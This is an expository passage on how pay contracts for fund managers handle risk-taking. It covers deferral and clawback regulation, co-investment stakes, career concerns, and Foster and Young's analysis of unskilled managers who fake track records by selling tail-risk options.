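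Good outside offers shorten the wait. Suppose another firm would pay the manager $500,000, so the contract must be worth at least that much to her. The investor can then no longer reduce her pay by waiting to learn more. The only reason to wait is to make the $500,000 depend enough on how careful she is, which takes about two and a half years in this example.

A manager who dislikes risk would want her pay spread over several dates. Inderst and Opp find that she should then need better results to earn the same amount at a later date. They see this pattern in private equity contracts, which often require the fund to earn a minimum yearly return before the manager shares in the profit, so the total return required rises with time.

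These arrangements depend on knowing how quickly evidence of carelessness appears. The investor in the example knows both collapse rates, but a real investor has to guess them. An unskilled manager can also outlast any fixed deferral period if the risks taken are unlikely enough to cause a collapse during it.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) examines what happens when the law requires banks to defer bonuses for longer than they would choose to. In its model, the bank's shareholders write the contract and want too much risk, because lenders who expect a government bailout charge the bank low interest rates. A deferral rule does not change what the shareholders want, and they can respond by changing the salary or the size of the bonus. The bank takes less risk only if the rule raises the cost of rewarding risky behavior by more than it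 raises the cost of rewarding prudence.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that a moderate deferral period reliably reduces risk only when employees have good offers elsewhere. They also conclude that a period far longer than the bank would have chosen always increases risk. They would rather require shareholders to put up more of their own capital, which makes shareholders care about losses.

Funds do not generally expect bailouts, so the argument does not apply directly to them. But a management firm that earns a one-sided performance fee can also profit from risk at its investors' expense. A rule that defers the portfolio manager's bonus does not change the firm's own fee.

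### Pay rules in 2026

Most deferral rules were written for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The EU has extended them to fund managers. Its 2011 directive on alternative investment fund managers covers firms that run hedge funds and private equity funds, and it counts carried interest as pay. For senior staff and others who take significant risks, these firms must defer at least 40 percent of variable pay, or 60 percent when the amount is particularly high. The deferral lasts at least three to five years unless the fund's life is shorter. Firms are also expected to cut variable pay considerably after poor results, including through malus or clawback. They may apply the rules in proportion to their size and complexity, so smaller firms have some latitude.

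Britain adopted the European approach and now plans to loosen it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates about 700 alternative fund managers and 100 managers of funds for the general public, published its proposals in July 2026. The FCA's *Remuneration* (2026) would let a firm's management decide whether to defer pay and for how long, with no minimum period or percentage. Firms would have to consider malus and clawback but would not have to use them. The FCA also asked for views on an alternative that keeps deferral mandatory for firms above a certain size. It expects to publish final rules in early 2027, so the old codes still apply.

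In October 2025, British regulators relaxed the separate rules that cover banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) sets a minimum deferral period of four years for all staff who take material risks, down from seven for some senior managers. A bank must defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of anything above that. The rules do not cover independent hedge fund managers, although the law firm A&O Shearman points out that they are relevant to asset managers in UK banking groups.

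The United States has no equivalent rule in force. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six federal agencies to prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at certain financial institutions. The agencies proposed a rule in 2011 and a revised one in 2016 (SEC, *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements*, 2016), but finalized neither. Three of the six revived the 2016 text in May 2024. *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (Reed, 2025) explains that the law requires all six to act jointly, and that the proposal never reached the Federal Register because they did not all adopt it.

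The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three, withdrew its permission to publish the proposal in March 2025. That September the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) moved the rule from its short-term agenda to its list of long-term actions. Nussbaum and Bernstein, in *SEC's Spring 2025 Regulatory Flex Agenda Signals a Strategic Pivot*, consider its prospects remote under the current leadership. Even the 2024 text would have missed most fund managers because, according to Banking Exchange, it did not apply to investment companies or investment advisers. A different US rule makes listed companies recover bonuses from their executives after correcting their accounts, but a fund can lose half its value without any accounting error.

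### Whether deferral and clawbacks change behavior

British bank regulators cut the deferral period to four years partly because they found in an internal analysis that 70 percent of the adverse outcomes of risk-taking in recent years emerged within four years, but less than half within three.

Under the new rules, a bank that awards a £1 million bonus must defer £468,000 of it, but can pay that out in four equal yearly instalments. After three years the bank holds only £117,000, or about 12 percent of the bonus, although more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to emerge.

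Someone who stays at the bank has more deferred pay to lose. If she earns the same bonus every year, the bank holds about £1.2 million of her deferred pay from several years just after each award. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that a bank may cut any of this, even pay for a year unconnected with the misconduct. It also expects banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation. Changing jobs can weaken the threat, because a new employer may compensate her for the deferred pay she gives up by leaving. The FCA's proposals would let fund management firms pay this compensation, but it could still be reduced or recovered later.

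None of this shows that people take fewer risks when their pay is deferred, and there is little direct evidence on fund managers. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Colonnello and others as evidence that employers adjust salaries and bonuses when rules restrict the timing of pay. They warn of this response based on their model, but evidence that it happens does not establish whether the banks became safer. Comparing American mutual funds that defer pay with those that do not would not isolate the effect of deferral either, because firms choose their own pay terms.

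The FCA estimates that simpler pay rules will save firms about £291 million over ten years. It accepts that pay may become less well aligned with long-term results at some firms, but it has not estimated the harm this would do. It plans no formal evaluation because it doubts that the effects of these changes could be separated from those of its other rules. Investment firms would also stop publishing the pay details that current rules require.

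Clawbacks that investors actually collect are even harder to count, because private funds keep their contracts and settlements confidential. The number of people subject to clawbacks is little help in estimating how many are collected. Hoffmann and colleagues report that in 2020 the British bank rules covered 1,746 employees at Barclays alone, and that banks had seven to ten years to reclaim bonuses in cases of severe underperformance. They do not report how many employees ever paid anything back.

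In the United States, a group of senators complained in 2026 that executives had too often kept their pay after bank failures such as Silicon Valley Bank's. According to *Bipartisan Group Of Senators Re-introduces Banker 'Clawback' Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Ballard Spahr, their bill would require the FDIC to recover all or part of the previous three years' pay from executives of failed banks with assets of $10 billion or more. A similar bill failed in the previous Congress. The firm objects that the threat of losing pay could deter good managers from joining a troubled bank when it most needs them. The bill would not apply to fund managers.

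Malus is easier to enforce than a clawback. A fund that has withheld $2.0 million can cancel it without the manager's cooperation, even if she has moved abroad or spent everything else she earned. If she thinks the decision is wrong, she has to sue. The threat works as long as she wants the money and expects to receive it if all goes well. To claw back the same $2.0 million, the investors need a person with remaining assets whom they can find and take to court.

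## The manager's own money and reputation

Co-investment is the manager's own money, held in the fund on the same terms as the clients' money, except that she usually pays no fees on it. A manager who owns a tenth of the fund bears a tenth of every loss as soon as it happens, so investors don't have to find her and sue her to make her share it. Her reputation is also at stake, because it affects what she can later earn from other clients.

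### What a stake prevents

Take the example fund at $90 million with its high-water mark at $120 million, and suppose the manager finds a bad bet. It would take the fund to $135 million with a probability of 40 percent and to $45 million otherwise. The average outcome is $81 million, so the bet costs the fund $9 million on average. A manager with no money in the fund still wants it, because a 40 percent chance of a $3.0 million performance fee is worth $1.2 million to her. (This leaves out the flat fee and later years.)

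Now let her own a share w of the fund. She earns the fee only on the outsiders' share, 1 − w, and bears w of the loss. In millions of dollars, the bet is worth

1.2 × (1 − w) − 9 × w

to her on average. This is zero when w is 1.2/10.2, or about 12 percent. A risk-neutral manager refuses the bet only if she owns more than that, which here means at least $10.6 million.

The stake she needs depends heavily on how bad the bet is.

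| Chance of reaching $135 million | Average loss to the fund | Stake above which she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $27.0 million | 2 percent |
| 40 percent | $9.0 million | 12 percent |
| 45 percent | $4.5 million | 23 percent |
| 50 percent | None | No stake is large enough |

A small stake is enough to rule out terrible bets. The last row is the fair bet from the discussion of high-water marks. A risk-neutral manager wants to take this bet unless she owns the whole fund, because her stake loses nothing on average and the bet can still earn her a fee.

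Only risk aversion can make the manager refuse a fair bet. Suppose she has logarithmic utility and $9 million in the fund, a tenth of its assets. If the bet succeeds, she gains $4.5 million on her stake and a $2.7 million fee, and if it fails, she loses $4.5 million. She refuses only if her total wealth is below $12 million, which means that her stake is more than three-quarters of it. A manager with $50 million elsewhere would accept. To judge whether a stake will discourage gambling, an investor therefore needs to know the manager's total wealth, which fund documents rarely disclose.

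A stake this large can also make her too cautious. Suppose an investment would take the fund from $90 million to either $120 million or $66 million with equal chances. An investor who spreads savings over many funds would want it because it adds $3 million on average. The manager would earn no performance fee, since even the gain wouldn't take the fund above the mark. Her stake would rise by $3.0 million or fall by $2.4 million, and with the same utility she again refuses if her wealth is below $12 million. So with $9 million in the fund, any manager who would refuse the gamble would also refuse the good investment. A larger stake doesn't always have this drawback. A manager worth $30 million, with $18 million of it in the fund, would refuse the gamble and accept the investment.

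She can undo the stake by hedging it. If she privately takes a position that gains $4.5 million when the fund's bet fails and loses $4.5 million when it succeeds, her stake and her private position cancel out. She is left with an even chance of a $2.7 million fee, which she wants however much she dislikes risk. To hedge, she needs a broker to take the other side and enough cash or credit to support the trade. The contract can forbid hedging, but then the investors have to monitor her personal accounts as well as the fund.

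### First-loss capital

Under a first-loss arrangement, the manager's money absorbs the fund's losses before the clients' money does. The table shows how a manager with $9 million in the $90 million fund would share losses under each arrangement.

| Fund falls from $90 million to | Her loss, ordinary stake | Her loss, first-loss stake | Clients' loss, first-loss stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 million | $0.5 million | $5.0 million | None |
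| $81 million | $0.9 million | $9.0 million | None |
| $45 million | $4.5 million | $9.0 million | $36.0 million |

A first-loss stake can deter a risk-neutral manager from taking the bad bet at a much smaller size than an ordinary stake, about 3 percent of the fund instead of 12. A first-loss stake of about 6 percent is enough to make her refuse the fair bet too, which no ordinary stake could do.

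But she will want something in return for taking this risk, most obviously a larger share of profits. If the contract gives her 40 percent instead of 20, the fair bet appeals to her again, even with $9 million in the first-loss position, because she gains $9.9 million if it succeeds and loses $9.0 million if it fails.

The arrangement is most dangerous once her money is gone. At $81 million her stake is worth nothing, but she has first claim on the next $9 million of gains. If she then makes a bet with an equal chance of taking the fund to $90 million or $72 million, she gains $4.5 million on average, whereas a manager with an ordinary stake would break even on average. Investors therefore need the right to close the fund before her stake is wiped out.

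### What managers own, and how their funds perform

Since 2005, US mutual funds have had to disclose, in broad dollar ranges, how much each manager has invested in the fund she runs. *Portfolio Manager Ownership and Fund Performance* (Khorana, Servaes and Wedge, 2006) found that almost half of managers had a stake, though usually a modest one. According to CXO Advisory's summary, *Better to Have a Fund Manager with an Ownership Stake?*, a draft of the paper covered 1,406 funds and put the average stake at $97,000, or 0.04 percent of the fund.

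Funds whose managers owned more of the fund did better afterwards. Khorana and colleagues estimate that risk-adjusted performance improved by about three basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each basis point of the fund the manager owned. Their abstract gives no period for this figure. The average stake is associated with 0.12 percentage points of extra return a year if the figure is yearly, or at least 1.4 points a year if it is monthly, as CXO Advisory reports.

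Stakes of this size are unlikely to improve performance by making managers work harder. If a manager owns 0.04 percent of a fund and her research adds $2 million to it, her stake gains $800. Managers may instead buy into their own funds when they expect them to do well. Khorana and colleagues found higher ownership in funds with better past performance, which also fits this explanation.

Funds that require their managers to buy shares offer better evidence that ownership changes behavior, because a manager who buys under orders isn't revealing a private forecast. *Managerial Ownership Changes And Mutual Fund Performance* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in ownership predicted 1.6 percent more alpha, the return beyond what a fund's exposure to market risks would explain, the following year. The gain was largest where the management firm had required the increase. These managers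 also traded more, which the paper attributes to greater effort. However, a firm that introduces such a rule may be tightening other controls at the same time, which could also explain the gain.

*Portfolio Manager Ownership and Mutual Fund Risk Taking* finds that managers with larger stakes in their own funds take less risk, judging by changes in the funds' holdings. The relationship is strongest among managers with the most reason to gamble, including those with poor past results and those whose pay doesn't depend on long-term performance. The calculations above would predict that larger stakes reduce risk-taking only for managers who dislike risk or whose bets are bad on average.

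Managers' stakes in hedge funds are larger but harder to measure. Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, in *Role of managerial incentives and discretion in hedge fund performance*, studied 7,535 hedge funds between 1994 and 2002. Their databases did not record managers' stakes, so they assumed that managers reinvested all their performance fees in their funds. On that assumption, the average stake was 7.1 percent of the fund and the median was 2.4 percent. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a return 1.5 percentage points higher the next year, compared with an average return of 12.2 percent. The percentage fee rate did not predict returns once they accounted for how many dollars the manager stood to gain.

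This kind of estimated stake partly reflects past success, because managers with better results have earned more fees to reinvest. Agarwal and colleagues control for the previous year's return, but a skilled manager could have been outperforming for much longer. They also checked whether very large stakes hurt performance, as would happen if managers became too cautious, and found no significant effect. However, caution should depend on the managers' other wealth, and they had no data on it.

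### Keeping the best fund for insiders

Better data became available in 2012, when the SEC began asking investment advisors what percentage of each private fund belonged to the firm and people or companies related to it. Gupta and Sachdeva (2019) used these filings in *Skin or Skim?* and found that, across 9,763 hedge funds in 2016, insiders owned an average of 16.7 percent but a median of only 3 percent. More than half the funds therefore fell well short of the 12 percent that would stop a risk-neutral manager from taking the bad bet.

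Gupta and Sachdeva matched the filings to published returns, which left 720 funds in 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in inside ownership, about 22 percentage points, was associated with 1.4 to 1.7 percent more alpha a year. The association held across funds within the same firm and within the same fund over time.

Their explanation is based on fund size and has little to do with effort. Many strategies can absorb only so much money before returns fall, so a manager with her own money in such a fund has a reason to keep it small. Suppose a strategy makes $10 million a year whether the fund holds $100 million or $200 million, and the manager charges outsiders 1.5 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits. If $20 million of the fund is hers, she earns $4.8 million a year from the smaller fund and $5.5 million from the larger one, so she lets more clients in. If $50 million is hers,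 she earns $6.75 million from the smaller fund and $6.25 million from the larger one, so she keeps them out.

The data fit this account. Funds with more inside money were smaller and took in less new money after good results. Funds closed to new investors beat open ones by 2 to 4 percent a year and had more inside money. Gupta and Sachdeva also looked at firms with a single fund that opened a second. The original fund did better afterwards if insiders kept their money in it than if they moved it to the new one.

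A manager's own investment in a fund may benefit the clients who share that fund, but it may not benefit the firm's other clients. In 2015 the chair of the SEC, Mary Jo White, reported that examiners had seen advisors give profitable trades to their own funds instead of client accounts, against their stated policies. In the 2025 published version of their paper, Gupta and Sachdeva suggest that managers may use inside money to keep profits from outside investors. A client who learns that the manager has $50 million in "her funds" should ask whether those include the fund the client is in.

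Gupta and Sachdeva caution that the relationship may not be causal, because insiders might just know which of their colleagues are good. If so, one might expect changes in inside investment to predict later returns, but Gupta and Sachdeva found that they did not. Foster and Young (2007) conclude in *The Hedge Fund Game* that requiring managers to invest their own money is not enough to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

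### Working for future clients

A manager with no savings still has a career to protect. Career concerns are the effect of present results on her future pay, clients and jobs. The standard model is Bengt Holmström's (1999), in which a worker's result each year is the sum of skill, effort and luck:

y = η + a + ε

At the start, nobody knows the manager's skill η, including the manager. Employers see only the result y. They work out the effort a* that someone in her position would choose and subtract it from y. The remainder is a noisy measure of her skill, which they average with the measures from earlier years and their starting estimate. Competition between employers then sets her pay for the next year at her estimated skill plus the effort they expect.

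Suppose the starting estimate, m₀, counts for as much as four years of results. After n years the employers' estimate is

mₙ = [4m₀ + (y₁ − a₁*) + … + (yₙ − aₙ*)] / (4 + n)

An extra dollar of results in year 1 raises the estimate for year 2 by a fifth of a dollar, the estimate for year 3 by a sixth, and so on. The table adds up these increases over a ten-year career, without discounting.

| Year in which she produces an extra dollar | Total increase in her later pay |
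|---|---|
| 1 | $1.10 |
| 5 | $0.46 |
| 9 | $0.08 |
| 10 | Nothing |

A fund manager works hardest at the start of her career, when employers know least about her skill and she has the most years left to benefit from a good reputation. In year 1, producing an extra dollar earns her more than a dollar, so she works harder than is efficient. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge her skill, so if she worked less, they would mistake the weaker result for a lack of skill. By her last year, reputation gives her no reason to make an effort. If skill changes over time, employers never finish learning about it, so some of the incentive survives in the middle of a long career.

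Investment returns weaken the effect because they depend so much on luck. If they were noisy enough for the starting estimate to carry as much weight as 25 years of results, an extra dollar in year 1 would raise later pay by only $0.30.

Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found that mutual fund managers' demotions and departures followed poor returns and their promotions followed high ones, according to *Fund Families as Delegated Monitors of Money Managers* (Gervais, Lynch and Musto, 2003). Dismissal depended more on results for younger managers, as one would expect if their firms were still learning about them. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios. This kind of herding protects a manager's career, because if she loses money on the same holdings as everyone else, her employer has little reason to doubt her skill in particular. As a result, investors who pay for active research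 may get a closet indexer instead.

The manager's employer can make her reputation more accurate. Gervais and colleagues note that she learns more about her own skill than investors can learn from returns. Her firm can see what she sees, but it has the same reason to claim that she is skilled. The firm becomes more credible when it has several managers and commits to firing some of them. For example, after two managers have a bad year, investors might think each has a 40 percent chance of being skilled. If the firm fires the worse one, the remaining manager is skilled as long as at least one of the two was, which has a 64 percent chance. In the model, firms with more managers make fewer mistakes in choosing whom to fire. A founder who runs her own hedge fund has no employer to vouch for her.

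### How much future inflows are worth

A hedge fund manager's reputation matters mostly because it brings in new money from investors. In *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach (2016) measured how investors responded to returns at 2,998 hedge funds from 1995 to 2010. One extra percentage point of return in a quarter led investors to add 1.5 percent to the average fund's assets over the next three years, and 2.1 percent to a new fund's. Lim and colleagues then valued the fees on the larger fund using models that included the fee formula of Goetzmann and colleagues.

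The table gives their lowest estimates for the average fund, where one percentage point of return is worth $2.11 million to investors.

| What the manager gains from one more percentage point | Amount |
|---|---|
| Performance fee | $142,000 |
| Return on her own stake | $190,000 |
| Later fees on existing investors' larger holdings | $282,000 |
| Later fees on new money | $248,000 |

Lim and colleagues call the first two items direct incentives and the last two indirect. They estimate that the indirect incentives are at least 1.4 times as large as the direct ones. The dollar amounts in the table give a ratio of 1.6. The average ratio across all their models and assumptions is 3.5, and for new funds the ratio is between 6 and 12.

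But these ratios overstate the role of reputation. The $282,000 comes from growth in the existing investors' holdings, so the manager would earn it even if nobody's opinion of her changed, provided that those investors stayed. Only the $248,000 depends on attracting new money. It is about three-quarters of the direct incentive, and still more than she gets from the performance fee. Her own stake is also worth more to her here than the fee, but this figure relies on the same assumption about reinvested fees that Agarwal and colleagues made.

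The indirect incentive declines steadily as a fund ages, much as Holmström's model predicts. *Pay for Performance from Future Fund Flows* (Chung, Sensoy and colleagues, 2010) found the same in private equity, where the incentive to impress future investors weakened with each new fund a partnership raised. It was also stronger in buyout firms, which buy established companies, than in venture capital firms, because a successful buyout firm can more easily invest larger sums.

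If managers do reinvest their fees, their co-investment grows over time, while their career concerns fade because they have fewer years of future fees to lose. In a 2013 draft, Lim and colleagues found no evidence that hedge funds use stronger performance fees to make up for weaker incentives of these other kinds. Funds where future inflows gave managers weaker incentives also had weaker direct incentives.

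A lucky manager also attracts new money. If investors move quickly into a fund after a very good year but leave slowly after a very bad one, future inflows act as another option for the manager, worth more when results are volatile.

### Starting again after a failure

The threat of losing clients deters a manager less if she can start a new fund afterwards. In the earlier calculation, a manager who expected all her investors to leave after a loss turned down the fair bet because it would have left her about $3.5 million worse off on average. Since the bet fails half the time, she would take it if she could follow a loss with a new fund whose fees were worth more than about $7 million. Fees are worth about a third of a new investment under the same assumptions, so a new fund of a little over $20 million, about a quarter of the size of her old business, would be enough.

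Some managers have continued their careers and raised money again after large failures. The partners in John Meriwether's hedge fund firm, Long-Term Capital Management, had invested much of their own wealth in it, so they had money and reputations at stake. The firm lost most of its capital in 1998, and a group of banks rescued it in a deal that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped to arrange. Meriwether opened a new firm, JWM Partners, the following year, and closed its main fund in 2009 after heavy losses in the financial crisis. Famous cases like this one are a poor guide to how often failed managers find new backers.

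Investors may have good reasons to back such a manager. In Holmström's model, a terrible year is only one observation among many, so a manager with a long record may still look skilled after it. Investors may also blame the loss on bad luck, or expect her to have learned from it. But their willingness to forgive makes the next manager less afraid of failing.

A ban stops a manager from starting again with clients' money. In the United States, the SEC can bar people who break securities law from working for investment advisors. The bar applies to the person, so she can't escape it by giving her next firm a new name. Whether an AI model has an identity that a ban could follow is a separate question. But regulators impose bans for misconduct, and losing half a fund on a legal bet isn't misconduct. A ban also takes away only the rest of a manager's career, so it frightens someone close to retirement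 much less than someone starting out.

Bill Hwang's career shows another gap. His hedge fund firm, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, and the SEC barred him from the advisory business. He kept trading his own fortune through Archegos Capital Management, a family office, which invests one family's wealth and has no outside clients. Banks lent Archegos many times what it owned. When it collapsed in March 2021, Hwang lost most of his fortune and the banks lost about $10 billion.

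## How an unskilled manager can earn a skilled manager's fees

Performance fees, deferred pay and reputation all depend on the fund's results, so they reward skill only if an unskilled manager cannot easily produce the same results. Foster and Young showed in 2008 that an unskilled manager can copy a skilled manager's track record for years without knowing how the skilled manager invests. Such a manager, called a mimic, sells insurance against rare events and reports the premiums as profit.

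### Selling insurance against a rare event

In an early draft, Foster and Young explain the method with a fictional manager named Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by at least 10 percent a year. At the start of the year, he sells 111 options. Each pays $1 million if the stock market rises by more than a set amount that year, an event with a 10 percent probability, and nothing otherwise. Buyers pay the expected value of $100,000 per option, so Oz collects about $11 million. He puts the whole $111 million into government bonds yielding 4 percent, which guarantees that he can pay every buyer.

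In nine years out of ten the options expire worthless and the fund ends the year at about $115.5 million, an apparent return of 15.5 percent. In the tenth, Oz pays out $111 million and leaves his investors with about $4.5 million. On average the fund earns roughly what the bonds earn. But Oz has a 59 percent chance of going five years without a collapse. Under a contract that pays 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of returns above the bond yield, he can expect more than $19 million in fees over those five years.

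A real manager would disguise the trade better. Foster and Young cite an example by the economist Andrew Lo, in which the manager sells options that pay out if the S&P 500 falls by more than about 7 percent within one to three months. They also cite Agarwal and Naik, who found that the returns of many stock-focused hedge funds resemble those from selling such options. The resemblance does not prove that the managers were deliberately disguising such a trade. The motive hardly matters to investors, because a manager who wrongly believes she can beat the market may take the same risks as a con artist.

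### Matching any track record

The general method works for any return. Suppose a fund holds w dollars and the mimic wants to multiply it by x, over and above what bonds would earn. She sells q options that each pay $1 if some event happens, at a price of v. To be sure of paying the buyers, she needs the fund and the premiums together to equal the largest possible payout:

w + vq = q, so q = w / (1 − v)

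She chooses an event for which v = 1 − 1/x, which makes q equal to xw. The fund then holds xw if the event does not happen and nothing if it does. She can choose options whose price is at least their expected payout, so the probability of the event is at most v and the fund survives with a probability of at least 1/x. For Oz, x is 1.11, so the fund survives with a probability of at least 90 percent.

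Over several years the probabilities multiply:

chance of survival ≥ 1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

The mimic can therefore achieve an excess return of 10 percent a year for ten years with a probability of at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 38.6 percent. The mimic can do all the trading on one day each year and hold bonds the rest of the time.

The second half of the theorem concerns the mimic's pay. Suppose a skilled manager who multiplies the fund by x with certainty earns a fee F. The mimic earns F with probability at least 1/x, and the expected value of her fund is 1/x of the skilled manager's. Her expected fee per dollar of expected fund value is therefore at least as high as the skilled manager's. This holds for any contract that never requires the manager to pay money in. It also holds if good results attract new clients, because her record is identical to the skilled manager's until the fund collapses.

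Foster and Young give the example of a $100 million fund that earns 10 percent a year on top of a bond yield of 5 percent, or 15.5 percent in total. They put the yearly fee at 4.4 percent of the fund's year-end value and calculate that the skilled manager earns over $80 million in ten years and the mimic somewhat over $40 million. But the fee they describe is 4.4 percent of the opening value, or 3.8 percent of the year-end value. The table uses the corrected fee.

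| Over ten years | Skilled manager | Mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fund survives | 100 percent | 38.6 percent |
| Expected fees | $74 million | $42 million |
| Expected value left for investors | $286 million | $110 million |

The mimic's investors would have had $163 million if they had simply bought the bonds.

### Why the usual terms don't keep her out

A high-water mark has no effect on the mimic. Her fund rises every year until it collapses, so it is always at a new high when she collects a fee, and after the collapse she has no further fees to lose.

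Postponing the performance fee until the fund closes does little more to prevent this. In the same example, a fund that survives ten years has grown to $352 million after its 2 percent yearly fees, and the final bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this the bonus's expected value, but the mimic receives it only if the fund survives. The chance of survival is 38.6 percent, so the expected bonus is about $16.7 million. She can also expect about $24 million in yearly fees, for a total of about $41 million.

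Even with the correction, ten years' delay costs her only about $1 million on average, because the growth she fakes each year makes up for the chance of collapse. The delay does hurt a manager who wants her money sooner, since the expected bonus is worth only about $10 million today when discounted at 5 percent a year. A clawback that always recovered the bonus after a collapse would have much the same effect as postponing it. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), the published version of the work, concludes that mimics can still capture a substantial share of the fees under postponed pay, clawbacks and even outright penalties.

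Requiring the manager to invest in the fund fails for the same reason that no ordinary stake makes a risk-neutral manager refuse a fair bet. Let X be the total multiple over the fund's life, about 2.6 in the example, and let her own a share s of the fund. Per dollar initially in the fund, a skilled manager ends up with

sX + (1 − s)F

where F is now the total fee on each dollar of the outsiders' money. The mimic can expect s + (1 − s)F/X, which is the same amount divided by X. This is more than the s she put in, so she still wants to run the fund.

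### Penalties backed by escrow

The remaining remedy is to make the manager pay when the fund does badly. The investors have her place a deposit, D, in escrow before she starts, so that they can be sure of collecting the money. The deposit earns only the bond yield.

If a skilled manager takes the job, she ends the year with D + F. If she stays out and invests the deposit herself, she has xD. (Both amounts leave out the bond yield.) She takes the job if

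F > D(x − 1)

The mimic has a probability of 1/x of keeping the deposit and earning the fee. Otherwise she loses the deposit. She takes the job if

F/x > D(1 − 1/x)

Multiplying both sides by x gives F > D(x − 1), the skilled manager's condition, so any deposit large enough to deter a risk-neutral mimic also deters the skilled manager.

The table shows this for one year of a $100 million fund with an excess return of 10 percent and a performance fee of $2 million.

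| Deposit | Skilled manager's gain from taking the job | Mimic's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.0 million | $0.9 million |
| $20 million | None | None |
| $30 million | −$1.0 million | −$0.9 million |

A larger deposit increases both the amount the mimic risks losing and the profit the skilled manager gives up by not being able to invest that money. With a fee of 20 percent of the excess profit, both managers refuse the contract once the deposit exceeds 20 percent of the fund, however skilled the better one is.

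### Where the escrow result can fail

The two conditions match only because the skilled manager could earn the full 10 percent on her own money. Matsushima (2010), in *Incentives in Hedge Funds*, points out that a capital gains tax breaks this equality. If she pays 20 percent tax on her private gains, the deposit costs her 8 percent a year instead of 10, and she accepts any deposit up to $25 million. The mimic, who has no investment gains to tax, still refuses above $20 million. A deposit of $22 million would then keep out only the mimic. (This treats the $2 million as the fee after income tax and ignores the cost of the skilled manager's effort.)

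The same gap would open if the skilled manager's strategy earned lower returns on small sums. If she could earn only 5 percent on her own, she would accept a deposit of up to $40 million. But in either case she would have to own more than $20 million to run a $100 million fund, so investors would lose access to skilled managers who are not already rich.

Matsushima also considers a manager who commits to pooling her own money with the investors'. If she has enough of it, no penalty is needed. A mimic would have to back the options with her own money as well as the investors', and would pay capital gains tax on her share of the fake profits, which can make the job not worth taking.

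The escrow result also assumes that the mimic gives up nothing to run the fund. Her expected gain is always the skilled manager's gain divided by X. If a ten-year contract leaves the skilled manager $5 million better off, the mimic expects to gain about $1.9 million, and she would stay out if she could earn more elsewhere. This gives investors some room to design a contract that attracts only skilled managers, but not much if those managers have far better outside offers than mimics do. The mimic's investment strategy also takes only a day a year, which leaves her time for other work.

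Competition between managers can also screen out unskilled ones. Lagziel and Lehrer (2018), in *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*, propose that managers put deposits into a common pool, which investors divide among the managers according to relative performance. A skilled manager can expect to gain at her rivals' expense, which compensates her for the profit she could have made with her deposit. In their model, only the best managers choose to take part, provided that no manager can more than double a fund within one period. Investors need to see only the returns, so the scheme is an exception to the idea that pay alone can never screen out mimics. But it works by making each manager's pay depend on other managers' results, and it still requires deposits. Lagziel and Lehrer describe their analysis as a study of what is possible rather than a recommendation.

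### Is the mimic really indifferent to risk?

Most people would hesitate to run a fund with a 61 percent chance of collapsing within ten years, but Foster and Young argue that a risk-averse mimic can spread the risk by starting several funds that use independent strategies and appear to have separate managers. With 20 funds of $5 million each, she could expect about eight to survive ten years, and her total fees would probably be fairly close to the average of $42 million.

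That plan works only if investors don't know that one person runs all 20 funds, because anyone who learned this would also learn that about 12 had collapsed. A mimic with a single fund cannot spread her risk this way, and Lagziel and Lehrer argue that investors could keep out risk-averse mimics by requiring managers to invest their own money. The earlier calculations suggest that the requirement works only when the stake is a large enough part of the manager's wealth to outweigh the fees.

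Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, model a manager who may have real skill but can secretly gamble to look better than she is. In the model, she can choose any pattern of gains and losses, and her best way to deceive investors is to sell insurance against disasters and add random noise to the income so that investors can't identify the trade. The temptation is greatest for an impatient manager whose skill would work on a much larger fund, because a better reputation then brings in a lot of money quickly. The model predicts that "fallen stars", who showed early promise and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble.

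In Makarov and Plantin's model, a high-water mark generally fails to prevent this gambling once clients add or withdraw money in response to results. They propose a long-term contract that changes the payment dates according to the manager's cumulative performance, while always promising her at least as much as she could earn elsewhere. The contract relies on time to reveal the manager's true skill, because gambling can mislead investors only temporarily.

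This is a stronger case for deferred pay than Foster and Young's analysis would suggest, but it addresses a different problem. Makarov and Plantin start from a model in which the manager and the investors learn about her skill together from her results, whereas Foster and Young's mimic may already know that she has none and only wants to be hired.

### What investors need to see

Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers need to distinguish themselves by revealing more about their strategies and giving investors precise, verifiable information about the risks they take. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* similarly argues that postponed bonuses and clawbacks leave room for manipulation unless investors can see the manager's positions and strategy.

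An investor who could look inside Oz's fund would find $111 million in bonds and a promise to pay out $111 million if the market rose far enough, and could see the problem without knowing how skilled he was. But holdings can be much harder to interpret. A manager can get nearly the same payoff by selling an ordinary option and buying another with a slightly different strike price, then hide the pair among hundreds of other trades. Foster and Young warn that it is extremely difficult to design a measure of risk that managers cannot get around with derivatives. Investors therefore need to understand the fund's strategy and how much it would lose in a rare event, as well as what it holds today.

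Disclosing a profitable strategy also lets competitors copy it. Matsushima reports that newspapers responded to Foster and Young's work by calling for transparency even if it prevented hedge funds from operating as intended. He considers this conclusion hasty, since taxes might solve the problem without disclosure.

Other proposals require less disclosure but still depend on monitoring. Kou (2015) combines a deposit with a "liquidation boundary", which gives investors the right to be informed and to withdraw their money as soon as the fund's losses reach a set level. For this to work against Oz, investors would need frequent and honest valuations of the options he had sold. If they saw only his year-end results, the fund could go from $111 million to almost nothing before they could withdraw. Trading restrictions, which Dybvig and colleagues consider essential to a good contract, also require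 someone to check that the manager obeys them.

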